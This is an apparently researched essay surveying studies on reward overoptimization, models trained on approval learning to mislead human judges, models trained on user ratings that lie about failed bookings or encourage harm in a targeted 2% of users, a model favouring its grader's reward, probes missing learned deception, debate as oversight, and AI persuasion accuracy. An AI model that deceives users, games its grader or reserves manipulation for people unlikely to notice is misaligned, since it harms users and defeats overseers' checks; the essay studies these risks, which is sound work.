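Further training made the model's behaviour depend much more on what it had learned about its grader. The experiment varied the amount of training, not the size of the model, and its tasks had little to do with pleasing users. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders on tasks like those it was trained on, but rely on simple habits of pleasing people in ordinary chat. Still, a model that can work out what a grader rewards could find errors that random search would miss, and laws fitted to GPT-3 don't predict how many.

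### Larger evaluators and more data

Gao and colleagues' other findings support the argument for a widening gap less than the curves alone might suggest. Larger reward models were harder to exploit. As the proxy reward model grew, β shrank smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. In the worked example, halving β to 0.125 doubles the peak gold score from 1 to 2 and moves the peak from 148 answers to about 24 million. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a similar pattern in more recent models. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making answers longer, whereas training against a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable and gave better results.

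With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models did little better than chance at any size. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

They could not find a clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If developers have M comparisons and let the policy move K nats from where it started, the achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

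√min(log M, K)

The proof treats the quality of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the others except their average. At most, the data can identify the best of the answers they cover, and the largest of N normal draws grows only as √log N. The smaller of log M and the divergence K therefore limits the gain. A company that collects ten times as many comparisons can make use of only 2.3 more nats of divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by 41%.

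To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached when selecting from up to 8,192 answers. Curves in √log M accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation, and still accounted for about 95% when the researchers randomly flipped a third of the labels. A curve in log M fitted almost as well in several cases, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. The researchers did not test the law with human preferences or with policies that change during training, and they leave both to future work.

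This is one way the gap could widen as the industry grows. If companies increase optimization much faster than the logarithm of the amount of feedback they collect, the extra optimization will exploit the proxy's errors. But the effect depends on those two quantities, and it would also occur with a weak model.

Accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well a reward model stands up to optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models against language-model judges, some of which reasoned before giving a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the story-writing models trained against them reached a lower peak gold score. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, a company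 that chose its reward model by accuracy on a fixed test could choose one that is easier to exploit.

### Larger policies

The most direct evidence on capability comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that a larger policy exploited the proxy no more than a smaller one did. They optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, expecting the larger one to overoptimize substantially faster. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was almost the same throughout.

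Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two model sizes are weak evidence for a rule. Later work has tested more sizes and newer models, and the results vary by task and evaluator.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to repeating the result. At the data company Scale AI, they trained models to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they measured what share of the newly passed criteria a panel of three much stronger models unanimously judged unmet. This share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, whether the model had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

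In some experiments, larger policies exploited the reward less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion, which relied more on simple features such as length. But in methods like DPO, the same network serves as both policy and implicit reward model, so this may only be another case of a larger reward model doing better. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less exploitation in larger policies, though some remained at 32 billion parameters even with the better reward design. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), which covers the widest range of sizes, found that with a fixed reward model, the average improvement from training fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as policies grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also found that larger policies gain less, but this result doesn't show whether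 they exploit the reward more.

In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, larger policies reached higher gold scores against judges that gave their verdict at once. Against the reasoning judges, the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, had the highest peak gold score but reached it around step 130 and then declined. A policy half its size peaked around step 320, and the two smallest peaked around step 460, near the end of the run. More capable policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, which would explain this pattern. Raychev and colleagues mention that explanation but say their data cannot confirm it.

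The clearest evidence that greater capability can lower the true reward comes from an older study of a different kind of system. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used nine hand-written proxy rewards to train agents in a video game and in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood sugar control. As the agents became more capable, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was the average speed of cars and the true aim was a short commute. Small policies learned to merge onto the highway smoothly, but larger ones learned to stop cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast and left the stopped passengers stranded.

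Those rewards had a fixed flaw that an agent needed some skill to exploit, whereas picking among a weak model's answers was enough to exploit the flaws in Gao's proxies. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. It also matters for assistants, because flattery takes no skill, but tailoring a misleading case to one person's fears does. A larger policy has little advantage in exploiting the easy flaws, but for the harder ones, capability may make no difference until it crosses a threshold, in which case tests on smaller models would give no warning.

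*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) includes a table of published trends, which lists findings on reward hacking under "worse with scale", "better with scale" and "flat or mixed". Most of the table's comparisons involve only two to five model sizes. On this evidence, larger policies do not consistently exploit a fixed reward model more than smaller ones do for the same amount of optimization.

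However, the most reassuring result, that larger reward models are harder to exploit, is hard to extend to users. When a company enlarges its assistant, it can enlarge the reward model too, but it can't scale up the abilities of the people who rate the answers in the same way. It can give them tools and time to check.

### From a model of human judgment to people's lives

Gao and colleagues used a model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment as the gold standard. Their curves show that when policies are optimized against a smaller model that approximates this standard, the two models' scores diverge. The experiments don't measure the gap between reported and real satisfaction, which is the difference between what people judge and how well their lives go.

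Applying results from reward models to people is an argument by analogy. A reward model predicts human judgment imperfectly, and optimization exploits its errors. People judge their own welfare imperfectly, so optimizing for their approval should exploit their errors too. This is plausible, but people differ from reward models. A reward model stays fixed during a training run, while people learn, compare notes and grow suspicious. On the other hand, a company can replace a reward model that is easy to fool, but not its users. And once a reward model predicts people's votes well, training can search for answers that fool people without collecting more votes. Experiments with human judges, and trials that follow users afterwards, could test whether it finds them.

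Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They note that labellers may choose options that only appear to match what they want, and cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Their own gold model shows how such an error can go undetected. For the riddle about something full of holes, the answer selected from 30,000 was a definition of a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the 0.48 for "A sponge", so the experiment counts it as an improvement even though a sponge is the correct answer. Raychev and colleagues found a similar problem in their stories. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from a highly rated policy began with the same line. Their gold model compares stories one pair at a time, so it could not detect the repetition across the whole set.

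Mahmoud and colleagues measured both grader error and gaps in the grading criteria in one experiment. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a much stronger grader removed most of the false credit, and the share of wrongly passed criteria stopped rising. Yet a panel of strong models preferred the trained model to the original on 86% of medical prompts when given the list of criteria, and preferred the original on 78% when not given it. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should include, so the stronger grader was applying an incomplete standard more accurately. Because the judges were all AI models too, the experiment shows only how one error can persist when the other is reduced.

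#### Why fresh labels fix only one of the errors

The usual remedy for overoptimization is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues work out what their law implies if a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with α and β unchanged from round to round. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the sum is

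R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The last term, βd log k, is the benefit of retraining. It grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, k. It also offsets only the β part of the law, which comes mostly from answers unlike those the reward model has seen, so the losses that lower α remain.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this over four rounds with small models. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, especially when they kept all the earlier comparisons and added the new ones. For most methods the improvement slowed after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth. Here too, the new labels came from the gold model, so they were correct by definition.

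Users' labels may be consistently wrong in the same direction. Suppose that 70% of people in the bookkeeper's position prefer an answer that urges them to quit over one that first asks about their savings. The standard reward model represents this as a difference in score of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of urging them to quit. Its estimate may be far off with few labels, but it will settle on 0.85 as more are collected. Suppose also that six months later, knowing how things went, 70% of the same people would prefer the question about savings. The difference should then have been −0.85, and collecting more labels on the day of the conversation would not correct the error.

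This is also why Aouad and colleagues' encouraging result on noisy labels is not very reassuring here. In their model, the noise averages out over many comparisons because it is random and depends only on the true quality of the two answers, whereas an error that most users share remains however many comparisons are collected.

Even if a reward model predicted users' votes perfectly, and so showed no overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense, it would still reward every answer that fools users. To correct this, developers need labels that contain different information, such as the same users' verdicts six months later. Those verdicts would help only if the assistant had not changed the users' standards for judging answers.

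## Experiments that train models to win human approval

An experiment that uses a gold model as the judge can't show whether training on predicted approval produces answers that fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with paid human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. They chose tasks with known right answers, so approval can stand in for reported satisfaction and correctness for real satisfaction.

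In the first task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for its choice. The passages came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The team trained one version to score well on a reward model fitted to people's judgments of such arguments, and another to score well on a general reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models.

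In the second task, a model wrote programs for difficult coding problems. The team had too few human judgments to fit a reward model, so they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. A pilot study had shown that people check programs similarly, with two or three simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about passages. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it. Judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

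| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers judged correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. (The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.) With the task-specific reward model, judges were less accurate after training than a coin toss. If about half of the answers were right, the figures for that setting also imply that judges rejected correct answers about 10 points more often than before, so they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more generous.

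Carelessness by the judges does not explain the result, since error rates rose for 71% to 90% of them, depending on the setting, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Their comments help explain the rise in errors. The original model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, or cited plainly irrelevant evidence. The trained model kept to one line of argument and invented more plausible evidence. Its programs were also harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its judge wrote but only 27% of the tests in the dataset. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58% of the dataset's tests, and its clear structure made the error easy to find.

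Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the models for being correct, and people judged 160 of the same problems. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. Judges' tendency to accept wrong answers grew much less than it had when the models were rewarded for approval, so reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain why the wrong answers became so convincing. The control also shows how approval can fail to reflect a real improvement. On the reading questions, the model chose the right option more often but explained its choices poorly, and judges often said they were unsure.

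### Problems with the training setup

The experiment became a standard citation for the claim that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute that it supports this claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had planned to build on the work and reran its published code. They first suspected a problem when the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

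Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the reading task. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The training code also cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. The researchers had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. In terms of the cost model, real help was close to impossible and the detection rate was close to zero, so the trained model could learn little except how to sound right.

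The critics then repaired one setting, the one with the general reward model. They switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, gave the full passage to both the model and its grader, and had the model argue before it answered. Accuracy then rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model had stayed at about 50%. (A training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%.)

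In a further run, the critics kept the newer model and prompt but put both faults back. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. This fits poorly with their statement that the two faults entirely explain the reward hacking, since the older model or its prompt must have contributed too. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall. The gap between approval and correctness also grows when approval rises and correctness stays flat, which is the pattern Wen and colleagues originally reported.

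Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether people would find the repaired model's remaining errors more convincing than before. They also did not retrain a model in the task-specific setting or in programming. In the programming task, they found that the code cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check.

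According to the critique, the original team replied that it had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work with incomplete information, and that human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the full passages either. The critics answer that those judges had other help and that the paper never mentions the limits. The second claim is not quite right, because an appendix lists what the reward model received and the passage isn't on the list, though few readers would notice its absence.

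Judges who had the passage in front of them, or could run the program, accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the critics do not dispute this. The experiment therefore still shows that a model trained against an automatic grader can learn habits that also mislead people. It does not show that a standard setup naturally produces this result, and the effect sizes on the reading task cannot be used to estimate the effects of ordinary training. The programming result is more reliable because the faults in that setup were milder, but it is based on ten judges and a reward that checked only two easy tests.

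If the control run used the same shortened passages, the model could still learn to answer better when it was rewarded for correctness. That would make the grader's lack of information a more serious problem than the model's.

For personal advice, the faulty setup may be more realistic than the repaired one, because developers can supply a missing passage but can't know what will happen to the bookkeeper over the next six months. An assistant can at least ask her for more information, which the model in the experiment could not do. Whether training encourages it to ask depends on whether people reward questions as much as reassurance.

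### Training on users' own ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback from users, rather than annotators, has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. Williams and colleagues, who share an author with them, explain why users may be easier to exploit. A model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that most annotators share, but it may know a lot about the user it is talking to.

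The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the model toward the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the lowest-rated sixteenth. They chose four settings in which they expected trouble: therapy-style conversations, bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

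Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed, and simulated users gave low ratings when they learned of the failure. The model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip. In the advice setting, simulated users who were unsure about starting a harmful habit became much more likely to start it. In the therapy setting, the model came to support whatever the user wanted to do, including violence and theft.

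Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only some of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest preferred sound advice. Even when the susceptible users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to encourage harm with them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. The susceptible users were described as gullible, but the model learned this behaviour just as well when the two groups differed only in their favourite colour. When the two groups' opening messages were identical and the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with the others.

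This finding makes the gap harder to measure and gives less reason to expect that users will detect it. Suppose that ratings overstate real satisfaction by 5 points out of 10 for 2% of users and are accurate for everyone else. The average gap is then 0.1 points, which a company could dismiss as noise even though some of its users are badly served. The cost model also obscures differences between users, because it assumes one detection rate for all of them. An assistant that can predict who will notice judgment-shifting can reserve it for those who won't. The other 98% then can't protect the susceptible users, because they never see the behaviour they would have objected to.

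Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem either. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse on them than before. Adding conventional safety data, up to three quarters of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved some test scores. The team also used GPT-4o-mini to remove problematic conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the model switched from lying about failed bookings to discouraging users from booking, which is harder to recognize as a fault.

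The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of capability. Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters all developed the same behaviours, so larger size did not prevent them. But the team barely adjusted the training settings for these runs, so comparing the sizes would not give a reliable trend. They also tried training the model to plan over as many as ten turns of conversation, which should make manipulation worse according to the theory of influenceable preferences. They found no significant increase compared with planning over one or two turns, which they attribute to unstable training.

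#### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users had no lives outside the conversation, so the experiment could not measure real satisfaction. Another language model classified which replies were harmful. Williams and colleagues also built the users' weaknesses into the simulation. In the advice setting, for example, simulated users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and gave higher ratings, which the researchers call unrealistic. Real users can stop using the product, but they may also have weaknesses that the researchers did not simulate.

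Williams and colleagues reply that they meant to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Since the model found susceptible users even when they were 2% of the population, the argument requires only that a few real users rate this way. This is a reasonable defence of a limited conclusion. The harm in a product would depend on how many such users there are, how often they leave ratings, and how much weight the developer gives approval relative to other signals. In the experiment, approval was the only reward unless the researchers added safeguards.

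### More training and attention to the grader

The experiments so far compare a model before and after training on approval. Whether the gap keeps growing with further training depends partly on what the model learns. It could learn separate habits that happen to score well, such as padding an answer or agreeing with a political opinion, and each habit would help only in situations like those where the model learned it. Or it could learn the general skill of working out what its grader rewards and supplying that. This skill would make many ways of shifting a grader's judgment easier, and the model could use it to exploit weaknesses that never came up in training.

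In the experiment on OpenAI's o3, later versions broke promises when they believed a grader would reward it, which points toward the second possibility. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a simple example from the same training run. When a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

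Højmark and colleagues also measured the model's tendency to favour the grader's preference on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As before, they changed the model's beliefs with invented documents, in which the grader's preference conflicted with what users or OpenAI's leadership wanted, or with an imaginary European law. They tested the model at four stages of the training run and averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The model favoured the grader's preference more as training went on. This increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, the balance between them changed little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority.

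Results were similar for models that another organization, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Switching the grader's preference on one style choice changed an ordinary open model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and its cheating counterpart's by 86. For a second pair of models, the changes were 2 and 15 points.

If a grader stands in for users' approval, a model that increasingly follows its grader should increasingly pursue approval, even at the user's expense. The same results suggest that developers could also benefit from this tendency. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise less often than the early version, although more training made the model behave worse when it believed that the grader rewarded bad behavior. The effect on the gap therefore depends on how well the grader can distinguish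 help from the appearance of help, and this matters more the longer training continues.

This is indirect evidence about assistants trained on users' ratings. The trend comes from a single training run that focused on capabilities, the tasks were short coding exercises, and the researchers had to change the models' beliefs to measure anything. A test like Højmark and colleagues', run on successive versions of a model trained to earn thumbs-ups, would address the question much more directly.

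### Persuasion with an opponent

Training has so far mostly made judges easier to mislead, but in one well-known experiment, more persuasive models made judges more accurate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used reading questions from QuALITY. Two copies of a model read the passage and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, while a judge who had not read it tried to pick the right answer. Debaters could quote the passage, and software marked each quotation as genuine or not. For comparison, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the adviser.

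| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were, mainly by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. GPT-4-Turbo, the judge in these comparisons, became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers did. People also judged debates, but the researchers did not test how people's accuracy changed with persuasiveness.

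Some arithmetic shows why an opponent matters. Let *p* be the probability that the judge believes a single adviser who is right, and *q* the probability that the judge believes one who is wrong. If the adviser is right half of the time,

approval = (*p* + *q*) / 2 and accuracy = (1 + *p* − *q*) / 2

Suppose that *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.5. Approval and accuracy are then both 65%. If a more persuasive adviser raises *p* to 0.95 and *q* to 0.85, approval climbs to 90% while accuracy drops to 55%. If the judge always believed the adviser, approval would be 100% and accuracy 50%. Accuracy falls because the added persuasiveness helps a wrong adviser more than a right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that this happened with their models because the models already argued well for correct answers, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

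In a debate, skill that helps both sides equally cancels out. The researchers rated debaters on the Elo scale used in chess, with separate ratings for defending right answers (*C*) and wrong ones (*W*). When two copies of the same model debate, the formula gives the judge's chance of choosing the right answer as

1 / (1 + 10^(−(*C* − *W*)/400))

Adding 100 points to both ratings doesn't change accuracy. A 200-point lead for the correct side corresponds to an accuracy of 76%. Accuracy rises only if the correct side's rating, *C*, grows more than the wrong side's, *W*. It did in these debates, probably because a debater with the wrong answer cannot pass off a fake quotation as genuine and faces an opponent who can find the lines that refute it.

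Khan and colleagues state that their results depend on this kind of verified evidence, because without it a debater could invent a different story. Their debaters differed from the judges only in having read the passage, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when debaters reason better than their judges. The single advisers were also unlike ordinary assistants, which aren't told to defend a wrong answer half of the time. The falling accuracy therefore shows that persuasiveness without opposition can widen the gap between approval and accuracy, but it doesn't predict what will happen with ordinary assistants.

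#### Later debate experiments

Later work also supports giving the adviser an opponent, but the gains are smaller. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic than in tasks with a hidden passage. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat a single adviser for every type of judge tested, and that people reached the right verdict 70.1% of the time after a debate.

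*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 human judges, stronger debaters and no hidden passage. The researchers chose little-known scientific and technological developments as topics, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, though they had only two options and were still wrong 42.4% of the time. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight on some than on others, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

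AI judges benefited less reliably. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their verdicts. When the panel members were similar, minorities with the right answer switched more often than minorities with the wrong one. On diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer switched more often. These results suggest that hearing both sides doesn't always lead judges to the right answer.

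### Help for users and for the people who train models

An ordinary assistant has no opponent in the conversation. The bookkeeper could ask a second assistant, but if its makers also trained it on users' ratings, it might reassure her in the same way. Two assistants trained to win her approval lack the incentive that leads debaters to expose each other's errors, which is that each debater wins only if the other loses. Even a real debate about her job would lack the genuine quotations that helped Khan and colleagues' judges, because no text records what will happen to her.

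Developers can use opponents earlier, when people or models judge answers for training. The user would never see a debate, but the assistant would have learned from a grader that is harder to fool. Carro and colleagues describe two 2026 experiments with this kind of training. In one, training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. In the other, training with a weaker AI model as judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

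Developers might also look for signs of deception inside the model instead of relying on judgments of its answers. Wen and colleagues tried this with a probe, a small program that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer is sound. Similar probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs when its input contained a trigger. But the probe did little better than chance on models that had learned to mislead while being trained to win approval. A company that tests its detectors only on planted faults could therefore overestimate how well they will find faults that arise from its own training.

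## Experiments on how strongly language models persuade

The harm an undetected fault can do depends on how strongly a model can influence people. To measure this influence, researchers ask people for an opinion, have the model argue for an assigned position, and then ask again. Half of the argument's central premise concerns how quickly it gets easier to shift people's judgments as models improve, and some of these experiments can test this because they compare many models.

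The most extensive of these experiments appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The model tried to persuade them using one of eight randomly chosen strategies, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could stop after two turns without losing pay, but they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more.

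### Scale, post-training and personalization

The table shows how much each change to a model or its instructions added to its persuasive effect.

| Change | Points added | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | 1.59 | 10.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | 3.50 | 8.6 |
| Persuasion reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
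| Persuasion reward model, companies' own models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
| Personalization | 0.43 | 8.5 |

The estimate for computing power comes from a straight line fitted to models whose computing power spans four orders of magnitude. To isolate the effect of scale, the researchers gave a set of open models identical post-training and found a similar slope of 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the slope was only 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so scale may not have helped those models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), both of which are probably much larger.

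The two versions of GPT-4o are about equal in scale and differ in their post-training. The fitted line rises 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. If it held, a developer would need about 160 times the computing power to gain the same 3.50 points from scale alone (10^(3.50/1.59) ≈ 160). Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the versions, so they don't know which part of the post-training made the difference.

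The reward model is easier to interpret because the researchers built it themselves. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted change, a method called best-of-n sampling. This method raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance. The reward model helped companies' own models less, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for selection to matter much.

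Personalization never added more than a point, whether the model learned about the person from its instructions, its training or the reward model. Its average effect of 0.43 points could mean that everyone moved slightly more, or that 2% of people moved 21.5 points more and the rest moved no more than they otherwise would have. The second possibility would be consistent with Williams and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to single out the 2% of users who reward bad behaviour. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues favour the view that people differ little in how they respond to political messages. That may not hold for personal advice, where users' fears and circumstances differ more.

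### More claims, and less accurate ones

Models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Strategies from psychology, such as telling stories or appealing to a person's moral values, were less persuasive than supplying facts and evidence.

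The researchers then had a version of GPT-4o with web search check 466,769 of the claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It judged 81% of the claims accurate overall, but the changes that made models more persuasive mostly made them less accurate:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a share of accurate claims 12.5 points lower than the August 2024 version.
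- Telling the March version to use facts and evidence cut its share of accurate claims to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.
- The persuasion reward model lowered accuracy in open models by 2.2 points. Imitation training, which did not make them clearly more persuasive, raised it by 4.9.

The researchers also estimate that a model combining the most effective settings would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. In the average condition, the model made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

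The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Models apparently made more errors as they fitted more claims into a conversation. This is mildly encouraging, because penalizing errors might not make a model much less persuasive, but a reward for opinion change does not include that penalty.

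Among the open models with identical post-training, however, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. This looks like the case in the cost model where both costs fall. The experiment can't show which falls faster, because opinion change and accuracy are measured in different units and accurate claims are only one part of real help. But it does suggest that greater capability need not favour persuasion over accuracy, and that much depends on what developers reward in post-training.

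### Experts, newer models and an older average

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition.

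| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to roughly human length and speed. Its claims per conversation then fell from about 37 to 12.

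The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from producing many relevant claims quickly rather than from unusual insight into people. That would help explain why larger models are only modestly more persuasive, since even fairly old models can write quickly.

In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and the AI increased them by 21.3%. Canvassers may not be at their best in typed chat with strangers, but the result shows that the AI's advantage extends to what people do with small sums of money.

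Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 people. They counted how many people supported a position afterwards, so their figures are not comparable with shifts on a 100-point scale. In the first experiment, all four models tested did better than a campaign video on immigration. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8.

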